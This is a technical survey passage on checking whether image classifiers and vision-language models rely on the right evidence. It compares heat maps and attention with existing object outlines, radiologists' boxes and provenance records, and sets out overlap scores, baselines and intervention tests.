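# Using annotations collected for other purposes as held-out checks on model reasoning

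## How an existing annotation can test what a model relied on

Machine-learning datasets often contain more information than any one model learns from. Photographs may come with outlines of the objects in them, medical scans with the name of the hospital that supplied each one, and film reviews with marks on the sentences a reader found decisive. Such information is a held-out annotation if it was not used to train the model, choose it, or choose the method for inspecting it. Researchers use held-out annotations to test whether a model that gives the right answer relied on the right evidence. The annotations were usually collected for another purpose, such as training an object detector or tracking samples.

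In one well-documented case, an image classifier identified horses correctly but from the wrong evidence. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses many small patches of an image into one long list of numbers and classifies the list. The two performed almost equally well on the class "horse". Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

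Bach and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for individual answers. This method works backwards through the calculation from the classifier's output score, dividing the score among the pixels. It assigned the network's score to the horse and almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's score to a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that the tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and was distinctive of them. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell sharply and the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

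The test score did not reveal any of this, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on the usual benchmark but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, the training pictures show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. A standard network learned to go by position. If two rules give the same output on every picture a source can produce, they have the same accuracy on any sample from that source, however large. The network's performance dropped to the level of guessing only when Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars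 and moons around.

Recent models still rely on shortcuts. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech, using either the full recordings or only the silent stretches, with different speakers in the training and test sets. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, one set of audio features gave an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings. That collection has only fifteen speakers, and for one of the two Parkinson's collections the F1 score was much lower on silence (0.46) than on speech (0.74). But a classifier that diagnoses a speech disorder from silence is at least partly picking up something other than speech, perhaps the microphone or the room. Some vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, keep part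 of their score when the image is removed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traces many of these surviving scores to constant answers that match the most common labels.

One remedy is to build a new test set in which the shortcut fails, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the stars. This requires new data and usually some idea of what the shortcut is. An existing annotation allows a test on the data at hand.

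### The parts of a check

Besides the annotation, a check needs a readout, which is any method that indicates which part of the input a model relied on. Examples include the heat maps above, attention maps, citations and the explanations that language models write. An overlap score measures how well the readout agrees with the annotation, but it means little without reference points. The chance baseline is the score that shifted, shuffled or random regions would get. The human ceiling is how well people agree with one another on the same task, which can be well short of perfect. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026), three radiologists beat the chance baseline on only four to seven of the findings.

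Outlines are held out only if they were used neither to train the model nor to choose the readout's settings, such as which layer to take it from, how to merge the colour channels, and where to set a threshold. A researcher who tries many settings and reports the one that best matches the outlines has fitted the readout to them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, did this deliberately to compare heat-map methods at their strongest. They tried ten ways of merging colour channels, along with variants of each method, and reported the best result for each, so their scores are upper estimates. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, chose the layer for their maps on separate data. Qiu's X-ray benchmark had no second set of boxes for tuning, and Qiu concedes that every design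 choice behind the paper's new readout drew on the same boxes used to score it.

Reusing an annotation is cheap because somebody has already paid for it. An existing annotation can also be more independent of the model than a new one. Someone who marks evidence to evaluate a particular model may know its answer or have seen its heat map, and either can bias the marks in the model's favor. The people who drew boxes for Pascal VOC 2007 could not have adjusted them to suit heat maps from 2015. An old annotation can still depend on the label, however, as when an annotator reads "effusion" first and then looks for a place to draw the box.

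### Four overlap scores

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses a single point. It takes the strongest point of the readout and counts a hit if that point lies on the annotated object and a miss otherwise. The score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

which they computed for each category and then averaged. Their chance baseline was to point at the centre of every image. That alone scored 69.5% on Pascal VOC, where one large object often dominates the picture, and 27.7% on COCO, a collection of more crowded scenes. The best readout reached 85.1% and 53.8%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag, scored 68.1% on Pascal VOC with one of the networks, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. A reader who saw only the 68.1% might well have thought it respectable.

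Intersection over union compares two regions, so a heat map first has to become a region, usually by keeping everything above a threshold. For a readout region $A$ and an annotated region $B$ it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions, and it is very sensitive to the size of the predicted box. Qiu points out that a box with $\rho$ times the area of the annotation cannot score above $1/\rho$, however well centred it is. One common readout produced boxes with a median of 5.92 times the annotated area, a size at which the limit is 0.17. Arras and colleagues object that the score rewards a map that fills the whole outline, although a classifier may recognise a horse by its head.

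The share of mass inside the region avoids both the threshold and the demand to fill the outline. If $R_p$ is the (non-negative) relevance of pixel $p$ and $G$ is the annotated region,

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}.$$

Arras and colleagues call this relevance mass accuracy. When computed with boxes instead of outlines, it is also called the energy-based pointing game, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Arras and colleagues pair it with a score that uses only the ranking of the pixels. For a region of $K$ pixels, this score is the fraction of the readout's $K$ strongest pixels that lie inside the region. Large regions get high values on both scores even when the readout is uninformative. Bach and colleagues had already corrected for area in 2015, when they used the Pascal VOC boxes to compute the ratio of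 average relevance per pixel outside the box to the average inside. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear against water and sky.

Rank correlation suits annotations that come in degrees, such as how long people looked at each part of a picture. It ranks the $n$ parts of the input once by the readout and once by the annotation, and compares the rankings. Without ties, Spearman's version is

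$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $i$. Identical orders give +1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Because only the order counts, an almost flat map can score as well as a sharply peaked one.

### A worked example

Suppose an object's outline covers 15% of a photograph and 30% of a model's attention falls inside it. If attention were spread evenly, 15% would fall inside, so the outline receives twice its even share. Attention density is $0.30/0.15 = 2.0$ inside the outline and $0.70/0.85 \approx 0.82$ outside, so attention is about 2.4 times as dense inside as outside, although 70% of it still falls outside.

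Evenly spread attention is a weak baseline, though, because photographers put their subjects near the middle, and a model may favour the middle whatever is there. A better baseline lays outlines from other photographs over the same attention map. If these borrowed outlines capture 28% on average, a preference for the centre explains nearly all of the 30% captured by the object's own outline, and only two percentage points relate to this particular object. The same 30% would be a strong result if the borrowed outlines captured 14%.

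The ceiling matters as much as the chance level. If people who answer the same question spend 45% of their viewing time inside the outline, then 45% is a more sensible target than 100%. On a scale from chance (0) to ceiling (1), the same attention map scores $(30-15)/(45-15) = 0.50$ when the chance level comes from spreading attention evenly, and $(30-28)/(45-28) \approx 0.12$ when it comes from borrowed outlines.

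The 30% figure does not show whether the strongest point of the map lies inside the outline, so the model could pass or fail the pointing game. If the figure is an average over a whole dataset, it could come from moderate overlap in every picture, or from 90% overlap in a fifth of the pictures and 15% in the rest, which would mean no focus on the object in those. Most importantly, the figure does not establish that the object had any effect on the answer. An attention map records how heavily a model weighted each part of the image at some stage of its calculation, and later stages may have made little use of the information from the heavily weighted parts.

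### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the terms usually used to describe this gap. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it encourages the judge to trust the model without good reason.

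An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

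From this they argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor human-made labels, because both bring in people's views of what the model *ought* to have done. The rule would exclude outlines, which are human-made labels. On this account, a high overlap score shows only that a readout is plausible.

The objection is correct about the overlap score alone, but the score still has a narrower use. To conclude that a model relied on the right evidence, one must show that the readout is faithful and that it agrees with the annotation. The overlap score measures only agreement, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from elsewhere. Faithfulness need not be absolute, since Jacovi and Goldberg expect it to be a matter of degree, sufficient for some models and tasks but not others.

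Keeping the premises apart also prevents a common confusion over misses. A peak outside the box counts against a heat-map method when the aim is to rank methods, but it may reveal what the classifier uses when that is the question. For example, a faithful map of the Fisher vector classifier should fail the pointing game on horses. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that one can regard such cases as the most insightful.

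Written explanations are easy to read, but they may not show what a model relied on. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning trace, the text in which a language model works towards its answer, to notes on a whiteboard by someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. The notes must let the writer carry on, but they can leave out most of the calculation or use words in a private sense that an onlooker would misread. A trace can therefore help to produce the right answer, and look like a sound argument for it, without being a faithful account of how the model reached it. Even when a model mentions a piece of evidence, that doesn't prove how the model used it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that vision-language models can describe a misleading cue and still follow it.

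### Why a readout and an annotation may disagree

When a readout and an annotation do not match, the fault can lie with the model, the readout or the annotation.

One explanation is that the model relied on something else, as the Fisher vector classifier did. The check is meant to detect this, but other explanations are possible.

The readout may be wrong about the model. Different methods can give different maps for the same answer, as can one method with different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning sign, but notes that methods that agree can still be wrong together. It is therefore useful to run the same check on a model whose evidence is easier to locate. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this with chest X-rays. Attention maps from vision-language models failed the checks,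 but heat maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers beat shuffled maps on every localization score, which showed that the scores could detect a good map.

Or the annotation may be a poor description of the evidence. A box around an aeroplane at take-off also contains a good deal of sky, as Bach and colleagues warn. Some questions have no compact evidence to outline. In an analysis of one vision-language model, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scattered attention in about 22% of the correct cases, overwhelmingly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Marking those down for missing an object would be a mistake. (The same analysis found the converse as well: in about 15% of the failures the attention sat tightly on the relevant object and the answer was still wrong.)

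All of these explanations lower the overlap score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Changing or hiding part of the input and checking whether the answer changes, which is called an intervention test, can help. Cutting out the copyright tag was such a test, and it is the reason to believe the heat map in that case despite the method's mediocre record in the pointing game.

Hiding any part of an input tends to affect a model's answers, so the test needs a control that hides an equal amount. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) covers the image regions to which a model attended most, and accuracy on a visual question benchmark falls from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering the same number of random regions lowers it only to 77.7%. This is good evidence that the attention map is faithful, and it required no annotation. The same design works with annotated regions instead of attended ones.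 *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covers the region that a radiologist marked and, as a control, a region of the same size elsewhere. It then subtracts the share of answers that change in the control from the share that change when the marked region is covered.

Where the readout highlights one region and the annotator marked another, the two interventions together narrow down the explanation:

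| Hiding the annotated region | Hiding the highlighted region | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | No change | The model used the annotated evidence, and the readout is wrong |
| No change | Changes the answer | The readout is right, and the model used other evidence |
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The model used both regions, and the readout and the annotation are each incomplete |
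| No change | No change | Either region is enough without the other, or the answer depends on neither |

In the second row, no intervention can show whether the other evidence is a shortcut or good evidence that the annotator overlooked. Someone who knows the subject has to examine that evidence. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends a similar pairing of the pointing game with a test that alters the image, to catch classifiers that work well in a way people would not expect.

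An intervention such as covering part of a photograph with a grey rectangle produces an image unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the rectangle. Arras and colleagues instead left the input unaltered and controlled the scene. They generated pictures of simple solids on a uniform grey floor, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The floor carries no information by design, so any relevance assigned to it most likely indicates a fault in the readout. This works for artificial scenes, but the background of a real photograph may carry information.

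Reasoning traces offer more places to intervene. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that cut the trace short, plant an error in it, add a hint to the question, or make the model unlearn a single step. The redundancy in the last row of the table is also a problem here. A capable model may reach the right answer despite a planted error, which makes its trace look irrelevant when the model may have compensated for the error.

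### Annotations of the right evidence and of the wrong evidence

The checks described so far assume an annotation that marks what the model should use, such as an outline in an image or a rationale in a text. A rationale is the passage that an annotator marked as the reason for a label. These checks test whether the model relied on what the annotation marks.

Provenance records list where a sample came from or how it was produced, such as the hospital, the scanner or the contributing study. A diagnosis should not depend on these details, so here the check looks for the absence of a link between them and the model's output. One of the five collections of speech recordings contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had their classifier predict the place of recording, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 from silence alone. This shows that a diagnostic model could exploit the place of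 recording, but not that any given model does. A link is also not always a fault. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a perfect model will report more disease there, so the link that matters is whatever remains after accounting for the disease itself.

Because of these opposite aims, the two kinds of annotation miss different shortcuts. An outline can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because any reliance on the area outside it counts, whether on a copyright tag or a stretch of water. It can't reveal a shortcut inside the outline. The Fisher vector classifier recognised sheep largely by the texture of their wool and ignored their shape, but the wool lies within the box, so the ratio of outside to inside relevance didn't reveal the problem. A provenance record can expose shortcuts anywhere in the image, such as the trace a scanner can leave across all of it. But it covers only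 the shortcuts that somebody wrote down, and Pascal VOC didn't record copyright tags.

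## Object outlines in photographs

Annotators drew boxes around the objects in Pascal VOC, COCO and ImageNet to train and test object detectors, which are programs that find where each object is. For many objects in Pascal VOC and COCO, they also traced finer outlines, called masks. Boxes cost much more than labels, so by the mid-2010s researchers were trying to locate objects with classifiers trained only on labels. They treated a classifier's heat map for "dog" as a guess at where the dog was and checked it against the existing boxes.

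Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game in 2016. They said their goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decisions, because they wanted maps that locate objects well. For that goal, an object's outline is the right answer by definition. Within three years, researchers were using the same score to test explanations. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) used the pointing game in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, where they called it common to evaluate heat-map methods against annotations of an image's content.

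Even as a test of locating objects, the result depends heavily on how it is scored. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain version of their method and a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not a zebra" from the map for "zebra". The contrastive version did best in the pointing game. But when they drew a box around the strong part of each map and compared it with ImageNet's boxes, the contrastive version was wrong on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%, the lowest error in the comparison. The contrastive maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at the object but not to draw a box around it.

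### The pointing game on one image

For a photograph of a kitchen with a sink, the first step is to compute the classifier's heat map for the category "sink". This category comes from the photograph's labels, so the game can be played whether or not the classifier would have named the sink. The map may be very coarse (one method in the 2016 comparison gave only seven cells along the shorter side), so the next step is to enlarge it to the size of the photograph and find its highest point. Zhang and colleagues then widened the annotated region by 15 pixels to allow for the coarse maps, and counted a hit if the point fell inside. The same steps follow for every other category in the photograph.

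In one kitchen photograph, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, which is a miss. In another photograph, the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. The paper presents both as typical failures and explains that faucets often appear together with sinks.

A large object in the middle of the image makes the pointing game trivial, so the evaluation also included a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On this subset of Pascal VOC, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the best readout scored 72.3%. That gap is almost twice as wide as on the full set, so the subset is much better for distinguishing good maps from those that score well by luck.

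By 2019 the scores on the full set had risen. These are some of the accuracies that Fong and colleagues reported on Pascal VOC for two widely used image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50:

| Readout | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Gradient (how much each pixel affects the score) | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| Guided backpropagation (a filtered gradient) | 75.9% | 77.2% |
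| Contrastive method from 2016 | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer) | 86.6% | 90.4% |

### The assumption that the classifier uses the object

The heat map may be correct despite the miss on the faucet. If the classifier learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets, the map correctly shows what the classifier used but is still scored as wrong. Zhang and colleagues attributed the miss to the two objects appearing together, which fits this possibility at least as well as it fits a faulty map.

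In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) object to the pointing game and similar scores mainly because an object's outline records only the evidence people *expect* a classifier to use. In their example, the annotation marks a baseball bat because people expect a classifier that recognises bats to use the bat, but the classifier may rely on the player and the glove. The scores are therefore least reliable when a classifier relies on a shortcut, although finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to compute a heat map. They add that the usual outline marks a single object, whereas a classifier may combine several parts of the scene.

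The mistake can also raise a method's score. If the classifier uses the player and the glove, a map that wrongly highlights the bat still counts as a hit. A method that tends to mark conspicuous objects, whatever the classifier computes, would score well on photographs of conspicuous objects. Guided backpropagation may be such a method. With ResNet50 it beat the plain gradient by five points, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test of whether maps depend on what the network has learned. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed that test, and most other methods failed it.

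*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct label, and the features that influenced the model's prediction. Object outlines record, at best, only the first.

### Classifiers whose evidence is known

Testing heat maps without this assumption requires a classifier whose evidence is known. Some earlier datasets were made by pasting an object from one photograph onto the background of another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe one that places COCO objects on pictures of scenes and labels each image for both the object and the scene. A good map should highlight different regions depending on which label the network learned. Kim and colleagues note that such datasets cover only classifiers that rely on a single region, and built a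 benchmark called SMERF to go beyond that case.

SMERF's images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white shapes at random places on a black background. An image may contain the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and it may also contain a large box, a small box, both or neither, which gives 12 kinds of image. Kim and colleagues labelled the images by a rule, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on new images of every kind. Since some kinds differ in only one shape, they could check which shapes changed the networks' answers. The networks reached at least 90% accuracy on every kind of image, and close to 100% on most.

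They used seven rules. In the two simple rules, the answer depends on one shape, either whether the large box is present or whether the letter is A or B. The other five are complex. For example, one requires both boxes, and in another the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise.

For ten leading heat-map methods, the study measured the share of relevance inside the shapes that mattered and the share inside those that did not. A method passed on a kind of image if more than half of its relevance fell on the shapes that mattered. On the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and two others did not. Even on these rules, adding irrelevant shapes to the image lowered the share on the shape that mattered, although the rule had not changed.

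Complex rules lowered the average for every method. Layer-wise relevance propagation and two others that had done well stayed close to the threshold of one half, while Grad-CAM fell further. Only one variant of one method succeeded on every kind of image that mixed relevant and irrelevant shapes, and it did so only for the rule that required both boxes. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the study, highlighted essentially every shape in every image, so a user could not have told from its maps which of the seven rules the network followed.

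Most methods did worst on an image with the large box and the letter B. The rule made the letter irrelevant whenever the large box was present, yet most maps gave more weight to the letter. This case is slightly unfair because the answer also depended on the absence of the small box, and a heat map cannot mark a missing object. The general decline does not depend on this case.

These are toy pictures, and the methods date from before 2020. But the decline also appeared in two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell well short of the threshold in its worst case, even on the simple rules. Ordinary photographs would probably be no easier.

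When scores are based on expected evidence, a method's success on single objects therefore doesn't show that it will succeed on a classifier whose reasoning is unknown. A user of heat maps does not know beforehand whether the classifier follows a simple rule or a complex one, and the map may look much the same in both cases. Even when the task is easy, the rule may not be simple, as the baseball bat example shows.

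A more recent approach measures the evidence instead of planting it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with six parts, such as the beak and the wings. They remove one part $S_j$ from an image $x$ and take the fall in the network's output as the true importance of that part:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen such images, which avoids the problem with grey rectangles. The network need not be accurate, because the test measures its actual behaviour. Researchers extended the design to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and found significant limitations across nine current methods. However, removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence, such as a beak and a tail that are each enough for the answer.

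### One outline or ten annotators

Another response to the objection is to improve the annotation. A mask gives every pixel of a cat the same weight, although people recognise a cat mostly by its face. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per image to circle the areas that best explain the object, and pooled the answers into a graded mask. They did this for 1,000 images from Pascal VOC and 100 from ImageNet.

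They then scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs against both kinds of mask, using the average difference per pixel. The two scores were closely correlated (0.90). They also asked 200 people to rate how well the maps explained the object. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the pooled-mask score and 0.27 with the single-outline score, so the pooled masks matched people's opinions better, but not very closely.

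Raters marked a heat map down for missing part of the animal, and were more lenient when it highlighted the background. This bias matters because people who judge heat maps by eye need to notice when a model relies on a shortcut in the background.

Pooled masks are a better measure of plausibility, but they do not resolve the objection. Mohseni and colleagues assume that the maps are faithful and state that their benchmark does not measure faithfulness. They also trimmed every pooled mask to the object's exact outline to correct for unsteady hands. If an annotator had circled the water under a boat as evidence, the trimming would have removed it. The pooled mask therefore gives a finer picture of the expected evidence within the object but still excludes everything outside it.

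### Is the score about the network or the heat map?

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that outline scores mainly measure the model rather than the explanation method. They demonstrate this on chest X-rays by training one network further in two ways, once to move its Grad-CAM maps into the radiologists' masks and once to move them out.

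For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all three versions classified almost equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.83 or 0.84 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The hit rate in the pointing game was 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 for the version pulled towards the masks and 0.03 for the version pushed away. For an enlarged central chest region, the three hit rates were 0.36, 0.93 and 0.00. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps for all three versions, so using the hit rate to grade Grad-CAM would have given three different results.

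The effect also occurs without tampering. In the 2019 results above from Fong and colleagues, the contrastive method scored almost eleven points higher on ResNet50 than on VGG16. A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold on another. Grad-CAM is well ahead of the contrastive method on VGG16 but slightly behind it on ResNet50.

The experiment does not quite support the claim that the score measures the *model*. The extra training may have changed which parts of the X-ray the network relied on, or it may have changed the heat maps while the network still relied on much the same parts. Baniecki and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered a network's heat maps without harming its accuracy. The experiment does establish that the score measures the network and the mapping method together.

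They recommend choosing the most reliable heat-map method available and using the outlines to examine the classifier rather than to grade heat maps.

### Outlines as an audit of the classifier

An outline can also help to examine a classifier without a heat map, because it lets someone separate the object from its background. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues published in 2019. They used masks to cut birds out of photographs, then pasted the birds onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

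A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, with results weighted by the training set's mix of backgrounds. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it classified only 60.0% correctly. The gap almost certainly comes from the background, since the same kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. This is an intervention test, so it needs no readout. But it shows only that the background matters, not which part of it, and a pasted bird may look odd in ways that also affect the network.

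Recent work combines masks, heat maps and interventions. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, studied three networks that assign every pixel of a photograph to a category, using masks from Pascal VOC and a related collection. If $s$ is the network's average confidence in the category inside the object's mask, the quantity of interest is the relative fall

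$$\frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

after hiding some pixels. They hid the most strongly highlighted fifth of the pixels inside the mask, and separately the most strongly highlighted fifth outside it. A large change in the first case means that the highlighted part of the object mattered. A large change in the second means that the network's confidence about the object depends on its surroundings.

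Maps made by hiding one region after another had the largest effect inside the mask and the smallest outside, which is not surprising, since the test also hides pixels. Gradient maps were faster and more stable under small changes to the image. A mixture of the two beat the better gradient map on the first measure in all 17 comparisons. These networks learned their task from outlines, so the masks are not strictly held out. The networks are also older designs, so the results are weak evidence about large vision-language models.

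### Audits without outlines

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use no masks in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They object that masks require someone to mark the relevant regions in advance, and that most heat-map studies examine images one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. That assumption often fails for medical scans. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it.

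The OSCAR method compares three networks. The first is the one under audit. The second learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute, such as gender, is balanced across the labels. The third learns to predict the attribute itself. OSCAR divides every test image into the same grid of cells and ranks the cells by their average value in each network's heat map. It then takes the median rank of each cell over all images, which gives each network one ranking of the cells for the whole dataset.

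If the audited network relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. Some resemblance is innocent, because all three may favour the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes what the balanced network already accounts for. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and $T$, $A$ and $B$ for the audited, attribute and balanced networks, it is

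$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If the audited and attribute networks have a correlation of 0.6, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with the balanced network, their partial correlation controlling for the balanced network is $(0.6 - 0.64)/0.36 \approx -0.11$, so their apparent agreement disappears.

In their main test on photographs, Achara and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 celebrity portraits to recognise blond hair. All but 25 of the blond people were women, and all but 25 of the others were men. The partial correlation was 0.96 with ResNet50, and the cells that contributed most lay in the lower part of the face, not in the hair. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative, while accuracy in the worst group rose.

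A network can contain information about gender without relying on it heavily. A simple classifier could read gender from the audited network's internal features almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.98, and did nearly as well on the balanced network (0.97), even though only the audited network depended heavily on gender.

The most persuasive result is an intervention, because correlated rankings are only indirect evidence. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of regions inside the audited network that OSCAR linked to gender and increased the weight of those it linked to hair. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the same weights to other places, it averaged 21.1%. The gain was smaller for a second network (17.2% to 38.0%), and there was little or no gain on chest X-rays.

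An outline around the person would have missed this shortcut, because the hair and the chin both lie inside it. But instead of an outline, OSCAR requires a label for the suspected attribute on every training image, so it tests only for shortcuts that somebody already suspects. It also requires two additional networks and enough balanced data to train them. Even in the large portrait collection, Achara and colleagues found only 1,374 blond men for a group that should have had 2,500. Like any overlap score, the result also depends on the heat-map method. A given cell must also show roughly the same thing in every image. That holds for cropped faces and aligned scans, but not for the photographs in Pascal VOC or COCO, where a horse can appear anywhere in the picture.

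## Radiologists' outlines and models that read chest X-rays

Outlining a finding on an X-ray requires a radiologist, and two radiologists often outline the same finding differently. The outlines therefore need a human ceiling, a measure of how closely radiologists agree. CheXlocalize, released in 2022, provides both for ten findings. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding labeled as present. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings on the test X-rays and marked the single most representative point of each, and their agreement with the first two serves as the ceiling.

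The CheXlocalize paper tested seven heat-map methods on classifiers that had learned from labels alone. Grad-CAM generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union was 24.0% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% lower. The gaps were widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Accurate classification did not guarantee a good map. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the classifier had an area under the curve of 0.969, but the strongest point of the map lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases.

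The radiologists' scores, which served as the ceiling, were not very high. Their best intersection over union was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM scored more than twice as high as they did. This is weak evidence that Grad-CAM located consolidation better than a radiologist could, because radiologists who agree on where a hazy patch is may still draw quite different borders around it. In the pointing game, which ignores borders, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists on any finding.

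The creators could not tell whether the classifiers or the maps were at fault. Two audits from 2026 test how altering the X-ray affects the model's answer, and one also scores heat maps. Together, they use outlines from CheXlocalize and boxes from PadChest, VinDr-CXR, and MS-CXR, which links phrases in radiology reports to regions of the image.

### Attention maps under three tests

Sadanandan and Behzadan mainly studied MedGemma-4B, a small open medical model from Google. They tested the released version and two versions fine-tuned to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. They compared these with LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, and used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls.

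The first test used radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays from PadChest. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 256 patches and measured the attention from the last piece of text to each patch, averaged over the middle layers. They then calculated how well the tenth of patches with the most attention covered the radiologist's box. MedGemma's coverage was lowest for the radiologist's box, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. The fine-tuned versions and other choices of layer gave the same pattern. LLaVA-RAD's coverage of the radiologist's box was only 0.012.

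The second test used 643 outlines from CheXlocalize, and its results are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that no readout from a vision-language model placed more than 22% of its mass inside the outline. But one of the two classifier controls placed only 20.9% there, slightly less than the 21.4% that MedGemma's attention reached after the heavier fine-tuning. The 22% limit therefore does not separate the vision-language models from the controls. Many findings are small and the maps are coarse, so even a useful map places some of its mass outside the outline.

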